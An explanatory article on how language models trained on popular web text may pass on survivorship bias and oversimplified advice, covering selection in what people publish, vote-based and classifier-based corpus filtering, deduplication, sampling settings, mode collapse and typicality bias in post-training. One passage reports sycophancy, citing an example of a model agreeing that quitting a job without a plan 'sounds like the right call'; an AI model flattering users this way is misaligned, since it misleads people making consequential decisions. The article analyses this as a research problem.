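# How language models trained on popular web text pass on survivorship bias and oversimplified advice

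## The claim, and how a language model comes to give advice

A large language model learns statistical patterns from a vast amount of text and uses them to write new text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models, and people consult them about careers, illnesses, money and marriages. Much of what the models learn about these subjects comes from the public web. Critics of online advice have long complained that successful people write most of it and that simple rules spread further than qualified ones. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from cases that succeeded, or passed some other selection, without the cases that failed. The claim is that language models pick up this error from popular text and pass it on to people who ask for advice. Popular text here means text that people widely copy, link to or upvote, or that is in fashion.

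Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Should I leave my job to start a company?" Many people have faced that choice, and some of them wrote about it. Those whose companies did well had a story to tell and an audience for it. *Business Advice Plagued by Survivor Bias* (2009), an essay on the business blog Smart Bear, opens by asking whether anyone reads articles by a founder who failed three times and never succeeded. In *Survivor Bias is a Bitch*, the Netflix co-founder Marc Randolph writes that successful entrepreneurs still give nearly all startup advice, and that readers listen more closely the bigger the success. Both pieces give the impressions of people in the business, without data to support them.

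Readers share the versions of the advice that are easiest to retell, in which the founder quit a job, believed in the idea and succeeded. Companies that build training corpora, the collections of text from which a model learns, copy pages from the web and keep only part of what they copy. Training then makes some replies to the question far more probable than others. The person who asked reads one of those replies and may resign because of it. People post some of the replies on the web, along with articles they drafted with a chatbot's help, and companies copy these too when they next collect text.

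*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) combines most of this into a single account. Training data over-represent dominant languages, cultures and ideologies, and next-word prediction favours likely continuations over unusual ones. People then absorb the output into their own writing and thinking, which creates a feedback loop. The review concerns style, perspective and reasoning more than advice, but its argument is easy to extend to advice, perhaps too easy. Applied to the would-be founder, it combines at least six claims, any one of which could be false while the rest held.

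| Link | What it asserts about the question | How it could fail on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Selection in the text | Pages by founders who succeeded crowd out pages by founders who failed | Forums and post-mortems may supply plenty of failures |
| Transmission to the model | A model that learns from those pages makes leaving look safer than it is | The model also learns from business statistics, and later training may correct the slant |
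| Narrowing of answers | Nearly everyone who asks gets one of a few replies | Replies may vary widely, even if all of them lean the same way |
| Loss of conditions | "Leave if you have savings and paying customers" turns into "go for it" | The model may add conditions that the popular page left out |
| Return to the training data | Generated advice reaches the web, and later models learn from it | Corpus builders may filter it out, or human text may outweigh it |
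| Harm to the reader | People who follow the reply end up worse off than they otherwise would have | People may ignore it, or their friends might have advised them worse |

### Why the links need separate evidence

Evidence that published text favors success does not by itself show that models trained on it inherit the bias. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, gathers good evidence that scientific journals select for success. In one comparison, standard psychology papers reported positive results 96% of the time, against 44% for Registered Reports, a format in which the journal guarantees publication whatever the outcome. Lee argues that a model trained mostly on such literature inherits a picture of science in which most experiments work, but presents this as a hypothesis. The proposed test is to give models the starting details of 200 to 500 finished clinical trials,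 withhold the outcomes, and compare the predicted chances of success with what happened. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) makes a similarly cautious claim about investment, that survivorship bias in the corpus "can" turn into a systematic preference in the model.

An over-encouraging answer would not show that a model had picked up survivorship bias from web text, because the answer could have other causes. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives an example of a reply its model should avoid, which is agreeing that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". Anthropic classes this as sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to agree too readily with the user. A model trained on perfectly balanced text could give the same reply because the user's message made clear which answer would please them.

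A model's output can also be narrower than its training text when that text is not slanted. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) distinguishes gaps in the data from amplification by the model, and notes that generative models generally fail to capture the full variety of their training data, even when the data represent the world accurately.

Evidence on the last link, harm, points both ways. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) tested whether selected examples change people's decisions. Participants saw five startups that had each reached a valuation of a billion dollars. One group saw a founder of each company who had dropped out of college, while another saw a different founder of the same company who had graduated. The researchers kept only participants who correctly answered questions about the one-sidedness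 of the examples. Participants then bet, for a possible one-dollar bonus, on whether an unnamed dropout or an unnamed graduate would build such a company. Those who had seen dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on the dropout. That is a very large effect from five examples that participants knew were one-sided, but a one-dollar bet has much lower stakes than quitting a job, and the experiment involved no language model.

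*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) did involve a language model. Participants discussed how to split a sum of money with a charity, with either a human adviser or the model. They preferred the model's advice, but neither kind changed what they did with real money at stake. People may hold firmer views about giving to charity than about the schooling of startup founders, which would explain why the two results differ. That people like a model's advice is only weak evidence that it influences them.

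### From web text to an answer

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as a function that takes a string of words and returns a probability for every word that could come next. More precisely, the model works with tokens, chunks of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, the model processes an enormous corpus and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to predict each next token better. The result is a base model, which has no particular role as an adviser. Given the question about leaving a job, it might continue with a forum reply, a second question from the same employee, or the first page of a memoir.

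Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example questions with good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model's answers are scored and it becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. The score can come from a second model trained to grade quality or, if the question has a checkable solution, from a program that checks the answer. After this stage the model has a default answer, the one it writes most often when a question comes with little context. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that studies most consistently identify post-training as the main cause of narrow output. Popular text can also reach the model later, because ChatGPT and similar products may search the web before they reply.

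A finished model can give different answers to the same prompt. In a process called sampling, software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next. A setting called temperature, written *T*, controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. The software raises each probability *p* to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

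In an invented example that treats the opening of an answer as one draw, the model gives 60% to an opening about savings, 30% to one about passion for the idea, and 10% to one about how many new companies close. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the software squares and rescales them to 78%, 20% and 2%. The warning about closures becomes rare, although the model's weights have not changed. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 and rescaling them is called sharpening. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become more even, at 47%, 33% and 19%.

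Raising the temperature can make a model's output less uniform, but it does so by making every unlikely token more probable, and most of those tokens are unlikely because they make no sense at that point in the sentence. Rios-Sialer cites findings that a higher temperature adds incoherence faster than novelty.

To compare answers, researchers need a measure of similarity in meaning, not just wording. "Save six months of expenses first" and "build up a financial cushion before you resign" share almost no words but give nearly the same advice. The usual tool is an embedding, a long list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. The common similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and around 0 when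 they are unrelated. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) notes that much of the work on sameness in model output relies on embedding scores of some kind. These scores can be misleading for advice, because "resign now" and "do not resign yet" can get a high similarity score for their shared subject and vocabulary, even though they tell the person asking to do opposite things.

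### Mode collapse, homogenisation and model collapse

Mode collapse occurs when a model's answers concentrate on a few options even though many would be acceptable. The term comes from generative adversarial networks, an older family of image generators. A network trained on photographs of every breed of dog might draw only three or four breeds. One can check a chatbot for mode collapse by asking it the same question a hundred times.

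Homogenisation is growing similarity among the outputs of different models, or among the work of the people who use them, so a test for it needs several models or several people. Homogenisation and the collapse of one model onto a single answer can occur separately. If one model always recommends saving first and another always recommends starting the company as a side project, each has collapsed, but the two give different advice. Two models might also each offer the same fifty replies, in which case their outputs match although neither has collapsed.

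Researchers use the term "homogenisation" loosely. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) distinguishes repetition within a model from homogeneity between models, and objects that the best-known study of them measured no human baseline. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) treats mode collapse as an older name for homogenisation. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), homogenisation covers similarity within a model, between models, and in text that people write with AI help. A reader who sees the word in a headline has to check what the researchers compared.

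Model collapse is the loss of rare content when successive models learn from the output of earlier ones. Suppose one page in 5,000 warns founders about personally guaranteeing a business loan, and a new model learns from 1,000 pages that an earlier model wrote in the same proportions. The chance that none of the 1,000 pages carries the warning is (1 − 1/5000)^1000, or about 82%. If the warning drops out, a third model that learns only from the new model's output cannot recover it. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists this kind of sampling error as one of three sources of collapse, along with a model too limited to represent the data and a training procedure that fails to find the best fit.

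Model collapse also has no settled definition. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight in use, which *Context Collapse* (2026) sets out. Some concern rising error, one concerns the disappearance of rare data, and another is sometimes called mode collapse, which causes some of the confusion.

### How many people ask

The most detailed usage figures come from Chatterji and colleagues, who had a model sort about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 by topic. "Practical guidance" held steady at roughly 29%, or about 760 million messages a day at the June 2025 volume of 2.6 billion. But most of it has little to do with life decisions. Tutoring and teaching made up 36% of the category and general how-to advice 30%; the rest was brainstorming and questions about health, fitness, beauty and self-care. Relationships and personal reflection fell under a different category and made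 up 1.9% of all messages.

ChatGPT has since grown to more than a billion users, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026), which still lists practical guidance among the leading uses but does not give its share. Like the earlier study, it covers accounts that individuals manage. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, warns that leaving out enterprise accounts and the coding tool Codex probably understates business and technical use, so advice would be a smaller share of all use of OpenAI's models than of the use covered here.

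Anthropic used a much stricter definition, counting only conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do, typically in the form "Should I…?", and excluding requests for general information. People sought personal guidance in about 6% of Claude conversations in March and April 2026, or about 38,000 of 639,000. Professional and career questions made up 26% of these, or about 1.5% of all conversations, and personal finance another 11%. The would-be founder belongs to this small group. Claude's users are not typical of the population, and an automated classifier sorted the conversations, but the gap between 29% and 6% surely comes more from the definitions than from the users.

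*Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that 49% of American adults had used a chatbot by early 2026, up from 33% in 2024, according to a Pew Research Center survey. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, and 20% said they had used a chatbot for medical advice, 20% for diet and fitness information, and 10% for emotional support or advice (*Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, Pew Research Center, 2026). The list of uses has no category for careers or money.

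Regular chatbot users ask for advice more often. Nearly all of the 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) already used chatbots frequently for other things; 45% sought a chatbot's advice on personal decisions at least a few times a week, and 12% never did. Microsoft's *It's About Time* (2025) describes a clear rise in requests to its assistant, Copilot, for advice on relationships and life decisions. GeekWire (2025) gives the sample as 37.5 million conversations from January to September 2025. Asking a chatbot for advice may also make people more likely to do it again. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants who had spent a week doing so felt more comfortable turning to it than to acquaintances, friends or subject-matter experts.

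## How failures and qualifications drop out of online advice before training

Before training starts, writers choose what to write up, readers choose what to pass on, and the builders of training corpora choose what to keep. Each choice can leave out failures or the conditions under which a piece of advice applies. The evidence that this happens is fairly good for writers, mixed for readers and close to absent for corpus builders.

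### Which stories people write

Suppose 2,000 people each start a company. Half follow a bold strategy, such as borrowing heavily to grow fast, and half follow a cautious one.

| Invented outcome | Bold founders | Cautious founders |
|---|---|---|
| Huge success | 50 | 10 |
| Gets by | 150 | 790 |
| Fails | 800 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If only the hugely successful founders write up their stories, the web gains 60 stories, 50 of which (83%) recommend boldness. All 60 may be true, since bold founders did have five times the chance of a huge success (5% against 1%). But readers can't tell from the stories that bold founders also failed four times as often. A founder who only wanted to make a living from the company had an 80% chance of at least that with the cautious strategy and a 20% chance with the bold one.

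A few stories of failure would not correct this bias. If one in twenty failed founders also wrote something, they would add 40 accounts from bold founders and 10 from cautious ones. Readers would then find 50 successes and 40 failures among bold founders, which suggests slightly better than even odds, when in fact 16 bold founders failed for every one who succeeded hugely. How these skewed proportions affect a model depends on how training works.

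In this example, boldness at least improves the odds of a huge success. The organisational researcher Jerker Denrell argued in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that a risky practice can look good even if it is unrelated to performance. Many organisations have already disappeared, so observers see only the survivors, and books and the business press concentrate on the most successful of these.

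Suppose 100 firms put all their money into one product, and half of them gain 10 while the other half lose 10. Another 100 firms spread their money and break even, so both groups average zero. The 50 firms that lost 10 then close. Someone who surveys the industry a year later finds 50 focused firms, all up by 10, and 100 diversified firms at zero, and concludes that focusing on one product is more profitable. That conclusion is wrong because the closed firms are missing, even though the survey is accurate and nobody picked the firms for a good story. Denrell expects the same distortion to make unreliable, poorly informed practices look better than reliable, well-informed ones.

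Krakovsky (2004), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that the idea came to Denrell at a seminar on people who had started several companies. The speaker said that these founders were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought that failing spectacularly would require the same traits, since a persuasive founder who sticks with a bad idea spends more money, much of it other people's. When he asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had looked at failures, they said they were interested in success.

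Publishing more post-mortems online might help less than one would hope, because people also describe failures differently from successes. Krakovsky reports Denrell's point that people tend to call the same decision visionary when it works and reckless when it fails. A reader who compared the two kinds of story could conclude that only the successful people had vision.

Denrell shows what selection can do but doesn't measure how much of it occurs. Lee cites a count for science, which found that researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results from a set of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, so no journal had the chance to reject them. A similar count for founders would have to start from a list of everyone who founded a company in a given year and then look for what each of them published. Without such a count, nobody can measure the imbalance in startup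 advice.

### Whether successful people give better advice

The imbalance would matter less if successful people gave better advice. David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson tested whether they do in *Tips From the Top* (2022), a series of studies with 8,693 participants. The main task was Word Scramble, a game in which players have 60 seconds to find as many words as they can in a grid of 16 letters. In the first study, more than 1,100 people played a few rounds and then chose whose advice they wanted, and they strongly preferred advice from the best performers.

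In the second study, 100 people played six rounds and wrote advice for future players. The best players thought they had given the best advice. The researchers then recruited 2,085 new players and, after the first round, gave some of them advice from a randomly chosen member of the original 100. Players did better after reading advice, but advice from the best performers helped no more, on average, than advice from anyone else. A similar study with darts produced the same pattern.

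Even so, the new players rated the top performers' advice as more helpful, without knowing who had written it. To find out why, two assistants coded the advice for seven properties, including how authoritative, articulate and easy to act on it was. The Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice* reports that only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful people found the advice. That number did not correlate with how much the advice improved their play.

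The amount of advice people write also matters for a training corpus. All 100 advisers in the experiment had to write something, and the best performers still wrote more. The imbalance is probably larger on the web, where people can stay silent and those who failed have less reason to speak up. That is a guess from a word game, though, and the game differs in an important way from the decision to leave a job. Young (2022) explains in *Top performers don't always provide the best advice* that the experiments concerned how to do something, and that advice on what to do may be different. A billionaire investor who cannot teach investing may still have tips worth following. Young adds that players might have gained more from a long list of suggestions if they had had more time to absorb it.

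### What readers click on

News sites often test headlines by showing visitors different versions for the same story. In *Reading dies in complexity*, Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024) analysed 7,371 of these tests from *The Washington Post* and 22,664 from Upworthy, a site for uplifting stories. They scored each headline's simplicity based on its readability, formality, character count and use of common words. They then compared the simplest and most complex versions within each test.

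Simpler headlines got only slightly more clicks on both sites. The correlation between the difference in simplicity and the difference in clicks was 0.055 at the *Post* and 0.022 at Upworthy. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in clicks associated with simplicity, about 0.3% and 0.05%. Shulman and colleagues argue that small effects add up across a large audience. If 70 million monthly visitors each read three stories, a click rate of 2.1% instead of 2.0% means more than 200,000 extra readers.

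The preference was much clearer in a survey experiment with 524 people, who picked one headline to read from a list of ten. When the researchers worded their test headlines simply, 69% of participants picked one of them over the control headlines, compared with 44% when the wording was complex. Professional writers, many of them journalists, showed no such preference. They also did no better than chance at guessing which of two *Post* headlines had won.

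*Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) found a less clear pattern in the same Upworthy archive. The researchers registered their hypotheses before they had most of the data, then compared 24,333 pairs of headlines. Readability had no significant effect, and longer headlines tended to win. The best single predictor was the use of words such as "I" and "my", which would help personal stories of any kind. A model using all the language measures picked the winning headline only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

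Gligorić and colleagues found that negative words helped a headline. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), which also used randomised headline tests, found that each negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it. A founder who writes "I lost everything" may well draw more readers than one who writes "How I made it". If failures are scarce in popular text, headline clicks are unlikely to be the reason.

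These experiments also provide little evidence about qualifications, because advice can be simply worded and still contain a condition, as in "Keep your job until customers pay you." Readers may reward advice without conditions, but none of the headline studies that people might cite for this claim removed a condition from a piece of advice to see whether more people would read or share it.

### What early votes do

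Voting affects training data more directly, because corpus builders have used votes to decide what to include. It is hard to tell from ordinary data whether a high score reflects quality, because good comments attract votes and votes may attract more votes. Two groups of researchers separated these effects with experiments.

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the song and band names, while others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers split this second group into eight separate "worlds", each starting with zero downloads and showing only its own counts.

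In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular ones less popular than among people who chose independently. The gap widened in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads. Chance also played a larger part, so a song could do well in one world and poorly in another. Salganik and colleagues used the independent group's choices as the measure of quality and found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the download counts. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

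In the other experiment, *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor worked with a news site similar to Reddit and randomly altered the ratings of some of 101,281 written comments over five months. An artificial up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised final scores by 25% on average. Artificial down-votes had no lasting effect overall because other users corrected them. According to Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, the votes attracted more voters, but at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinion of the comment.

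MIT News reports that up-votes led to more up-votes under stories about business, politics, and culture and society, but not under stories about economics or information technology. Advice on starting a company fits most naturally under business, so a reply giving such advice could reach the top of a thread partly because one early visitor liked it.

Herding of this kind amplifies whatever preference the first voters had and adds a good deal of luck. It doesn't inherently favor success stories or simple rules, because an early vote for a careful, qualified answer would attract later votes just as well. A high score is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that many people independently judged the advice to be good.

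### How votes entered training data

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model trained on WebText, a corpus of millions of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI included only links whose posts had received at least 3 karma, Reddit's measure of up-votes minus down-votes. The researchers treat this score as a sign that other users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny" (quoted in service-science.info's *Annotated Bibliography Item*). A funny page about quitting a job therefore qualified as easily as an accurate one. Because the threshold was so low, a single early vote could also determine whether a page was included.

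Later datasets extended the influence of those votes to pages that nobody had linked to on Reddit. *The Pile* (2021), an open collection of 800 gigabytes of text, used a filter to pick good pages from a general crawl of the web. The filter was trained to recognise pages similar to those in OpenWebText2, an open successor to WebText, and at the chosen setting it kept about 24% of what it scored.

*Dolma* (2024), a corpus of three trillion tokens, includes text from Reddit itself but excludes comments with fewer than 3 votes. The paper's stated reason is that low scores are common deep inside long threads and on posts likely to start emotional arguments. The corpus also excludes comments shorter than 500 characters, roughly 80 or 90 words. This removes replies like "just go for it" and keeps those long enough to contain some conditions, so not every filter selects for slogans.

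The most direct example is a much smaller dataset. *TuringAdvice* (2020) collected 616,000 replies to 188,000 requests for advice on Reddit forums about relationships, dating, legal trouble and similar subjects, to train and test models on giving advice. It excluded replies that scored below 10 or less than a tenth of the top reply's score. If "leave him" had 4,000 points, a reply with 350 points that asked for more information first would be left out. The rule removes any view that is unpopular enough, though nobody designed it to remove doubt. Votes may matter again later, when a chatbot searches the web before it answers.

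### How a quality filter scores a page

Most builders of large corpora now use a classifier, a small program that learns to tell two kinds of text apart. The pipeline behind *DataComp-LM* (2024), or DCLM, is a well-documented example, and many later projects have borrowed from it. It starts from 200 billion documents that the non-profit Common Crawl copied from the web, and it works as follows:

1. Software extracts the text from each page, applies fixed rules against spam and broken text, and removes duplicates.
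2. The builders assemble about 400,000 training examples. Half are "good" text, which comes from two sources: OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers that mostly came from language models, and high-scoring answers from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, where people ask for explanations a layperson can follow. The other half are random web pages.
3. A simple classifier called fastText learns which words and short phrases separate the two halves.
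4. The classifier gives every page a score between 0 and 1, and the builders keep the top 10%.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) explains that if the classifier works perfectly, a page's score equals *g* / (*g* + *w*), where *g* is how common that kind of page is among the good examples and *w* is how common it is on the ordinary web. The score depends on the ratio of *g* to *w*, so a page of a kind that is common among the good examples can still be filtered out if that kind is also common on the ordinary web. The invented figures below assume that a page needs a score of 0.8 to reach the top 10%.

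| Invented kind of page | *g*, per million good examples | *w*, per million web pages | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article urging readers to follow their passion | 20 | 40 | 0.33 | Discarded |
| Plain explanation of why new companies close | 6 | 1 | 0.86 | Kept |
| Rambling diary of a founder whose company failed | 1 | 4 | 0.20 | Discarded |

Of the three, the passion article is the most common type among the good examples, but it is even more common on the ordinary web, so the filter drops it. The filter also drops the diary, and it would give about the same score to a rambling diary by a founder who got rich. The score doesn't depend on how the story ended or whether the advice was sound.

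Nait Saada and colleagues give good reason to doubt that a corpus built to resemble Explain Like I'm Five will produce models that oversimplify. They trained small models on web pages that such classifiers had selected, using five different sets of good examples. As the selection became stricter, the models generally did better on a test of school science questions. Yet for four of the five sets, including the one DCLM used, a strict enough selection made the models worse at predicting the good examples themselves. The selected pages mostly differ from ordinary web text, but need not look much like the examples. The researchers conclude that the classifier's score has more to do with style and subject than with quality in any deeper sense.

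Style can still affect which accounts of failure survive filtering. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reproduced the DCLM set-up and inspected the odd cases. It suggests that the classifier had learned to treat news articles, and other text not in question-and-answer form, as low quality. Local news is one of the places where people report a company's closure without trying to sell a lesson. If this is right, the filter would discard some of those reports because of their format, although nobody seems to have checked this for business news.

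DCLM tested several filters, including PageRank, which scores a page by how many others link to it and how well linked those are. Models trained on the top 20% by this measure averaged 26.1 on a group of 22 tests, below the 27.5 of models trained without the extra filter. Models trained on text selected by the classifier based on OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five averaged 30.2. The tests cover general knowledge, reading and reasoning, but none compares a piece of advice with what happened to people who took it, so a filter can score highest regardless of how it affects the advice in the training data.

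### What open corpora did in 2025 and 2026

Reddit votes still influence newer pipelines. *GneissWeb* (2025) reuses the DCLM classifier and adds a second one trained partly on pages that a language model had rated highly educational. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the DCLM recipe in detail, including its reliance on karma, but proposes a method that aims for variety in the selected text.

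Newer pipelines rely more on ratings of educational value. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that scores pages from 0 to 5 for their suitability for primary and grade school teaching. It keeps the top 50% in one training phase and the top 35% in a later one, and it also favours subjects such as science and technical documentation. Memoirs of successful startups and honest accounts of failed ones would presumably both score poorly on that scale, so both may take up less of the corpus.

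*Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of fully open models, describes a method that treats subjects more evenly. The builders sort deduplicated pages into 24 topics and divide each topic into 20 quality tiers, which gives 480 groups to draw from. A page about running a company is thus ranked against other pages on its topic, not against physics lecture notes. The builders then choose how much of each topic to include. This keeps a subject from disappearing, but which of its pages are kept still depends on the quality ranking.

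Other builders target the kind of text that critics of online advice complain about. The last filter in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) is meant to remove well-formed pages that are "generic, promotional, or low-value". Many online success stories advertise a course or a consultancy, and a filter that did this well would remove many of them. All of these projects publish their methods, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose much less about the data behind the chatbots that most people use, so their filters may differ.

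### What filtering and deduplication improve

Critics of filtering sometimes underestimate how much spam and garbled text an unfiltered crawl contains. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) examined the 25 highest-scoring and 25 lowest-scoring samples for each of its classifiers. The highest were well structured and rich in knowledge, and the lowest were poorly written or uninformative. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), on building an Arabic corpus, reports that its filtering loses a little useful text but argues that removing far more noise makes up for it. Careful writing and careful advice probably go together to some extent, so filters like these may raise the share of advice that states its conditions, but the studies checked only the quality of the writing.

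Deduplication works against popularity more directly. If 300 websites repost the same article, "Ten habits of founders who made it", a model trained on the raw crawl would process it 300 times. DCLM tested two ways of finding such copies. MinHash compares compact fingerprints of the phrases in each page, while a Bloom filter keeps a compressed record of phrases it has already processed and drops text that consists largely of repeats. The two methods gave similar results, and either would cut the 300 copies to one or a few. DCLM gives less memorisation and more varied data as the reasons for deduplicating.

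Neither method can detect the same idea in different words. If 40 bloggers each retell the ten habits in their own way, all 40 versions remain, and the advice still appears about 41 times in the corpus. DCLM also tested a method that removes pages with similar meaning, which might have caught the retellings, but models trained with it scored slightly lower than those trained without it (27.1 against 27.5), and DCLM left it out. Deduplication therefore reduces the effect of copying much more than the effect of popularity, so a rule that thousands of people repeat in their own words keeps most of its numerical advantage in training.

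### Whether anyone has measured the effect on success stories

No published study appears to measure how any of these filters treat success stories, or whether they penalize pages for qualifying their advice. The studies compare filters by the test scores of the resulting models, or by checking samples for general quality.

The effect of filtering looks measurable, because DCLM's raw pool and filtered corpus are both public. A researcher could collect pages from each in which people describe leaving a job to start a company, label how each story ended and whether the advice had conditions, and compare the proportions. It is hard to predict whether filtering would raise or lower the share of stories that recommend boldness, since a classifier that discards news reports of closures may also discard the sales pages of people who got rich.

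## How training turns common text into default answers

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token. It gets its best possible score by matching how often each continuation occurs in the training text. People often say that a model gives back the average of that text, but pretraining has a different aim.

In the invented example of 2,000 founders, the successful ones wrote 60 stories, 50 of which recommended boldness, so the odds are 5 to 1. Suppose a model is trained to predict which kind of advice each story contains, with a penalty of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If the model gives bold advice a probability of 83%, its average penalty is about 0.45 per story, the lowest possible. At 99%, the penalty is almost zero on the 50 bold stories but so large on the 10 cautious ones that the average rises to 0.78. The model that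 settles on 83% has learned the survivorship bias in full, but its advice is no more uniform than the stories were.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, prove a general version of this point. They measure variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. The model's collision probability can differ from the text's by at most the square root of the model's excess penalty, which is how far its average penalty exceeds the lowest possible average. The founders' stories have a collision probability of 72%, so a model with an excess penalty of 0.01 must have one between 62% and 82%. A model that has learned varied text well therefore can't give the same answer every time.

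When people complain that chatbots "regress to the average", they usually mean that answers move towards the most common one, which may be quite different from the average. Suppose half of all pages advise founders to save six months of expenses before they resign, 30% recommend three months, and 20% recommend two years. The average is 8.7 months, which no page recommends. A model whose answers have narrowed will recommend six months nearly every time. If the most common advice is extreme, narrowing makes the answers more extreme.

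### Missing context and sampling settings

A short question leaves out most of what good advice depends on. Suppose, again with invented figures, that four-fifths of the pages about leaving a job concern single people with savings, and 90% of those pages recommend leaving. The other fifth concern parents with a mortgage, and 20% of those recommend leaving. A model that has learned these proportions exactly will recommend leaving 76% of the time when a user gives no personal details (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2). A parent with a mortgage who doesn't mention these details therefore gets an answer based mostly on pages about single people with savings.

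The 76–24 split is more even than the split for either group, so the missing context hasn't narrowed the answers by itself. But everyone who asks the question without context now gets an answer drawn from the same mixture, and anything that later favours the majority answer will favour it for all of them. Sharpening with an exponent of 2, for example, would raise the parent's chance of being told to leave from 76% to 91%.

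Sampling settings can have such an effect. Besides lowering the temperature, many systems use top-*p* sampling, which keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p* and discards the rest. In the earlier example, with three openings at 60%, 30% and 10%, a *p* of 0.9 keeps only the first two, now at 67% and 33%, so the warning about how many companies close never appears.

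In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) measured the effect of these settings by asking a small tuned model for metaphors about five subjects, such as time and hope. At a temperature of 1 and a *p* of 0.9, the most common metaphor for each subject made up 39% of the answers on average. Lowering *p* to 0.7 raised this to 48%. Keeping every token lowered it to 30%, and a temperature of 1.2 lowered it to 28%. The most common metaphor almost never changed. Sampling settings affected how often the default answer came up, but most of the preference for it was in the model's weights.

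### Typicality bias

Post-training can teach a model to prefer familiar answers, and the people who rate the answers may be one reason. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that raters favour familiar-sounding text even when an unusual answer is just as good. They call this typicality bias and link it to psychological research in which people judge text that is easy to process to be more truthful and better.

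Their argument starts from the usual goal of tuning a model on ratings, which is to get a high reward while staying close to a reference model, the version from which this training starts. Song (2026) describes the same goal in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*. Their result follows in four steps.

1. Let *x* be the question and *y* a complete answer. The reward is r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x). Here r_true is the real quality of the answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives it, which serves as the measure of how typical it is. The number α is the weight that raters put on typicality, and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the question.
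2. Training looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus β times its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero if they match. A large β keeps the new model close to the old one.
3. Mathematicians know the exact solution to this problem. The new probability of an answer is proportional to π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).
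4. Putting the reward from step 1 into this solution turns the typicality term into a power, because exp((α/β) log π_ref) equals π_ref^(α/β). The noise is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels. The outcome is:

π_new(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

When two answers are equally good, the odds between them after training are the original odds raised to the exponent. Any positive α makes the exponent larger than 1, so the more common answer becomes even more likely. In the founders example, suppose that bold and cautious advice are equally good answers and that α equals β, which makes the exponent 2. Odds of 5 to 1 in favor of bold advice then become 25 to 1, and its share rises from 83% to 96%, so only one reader in 26 gets the cautious advice that appeared in one story in six.

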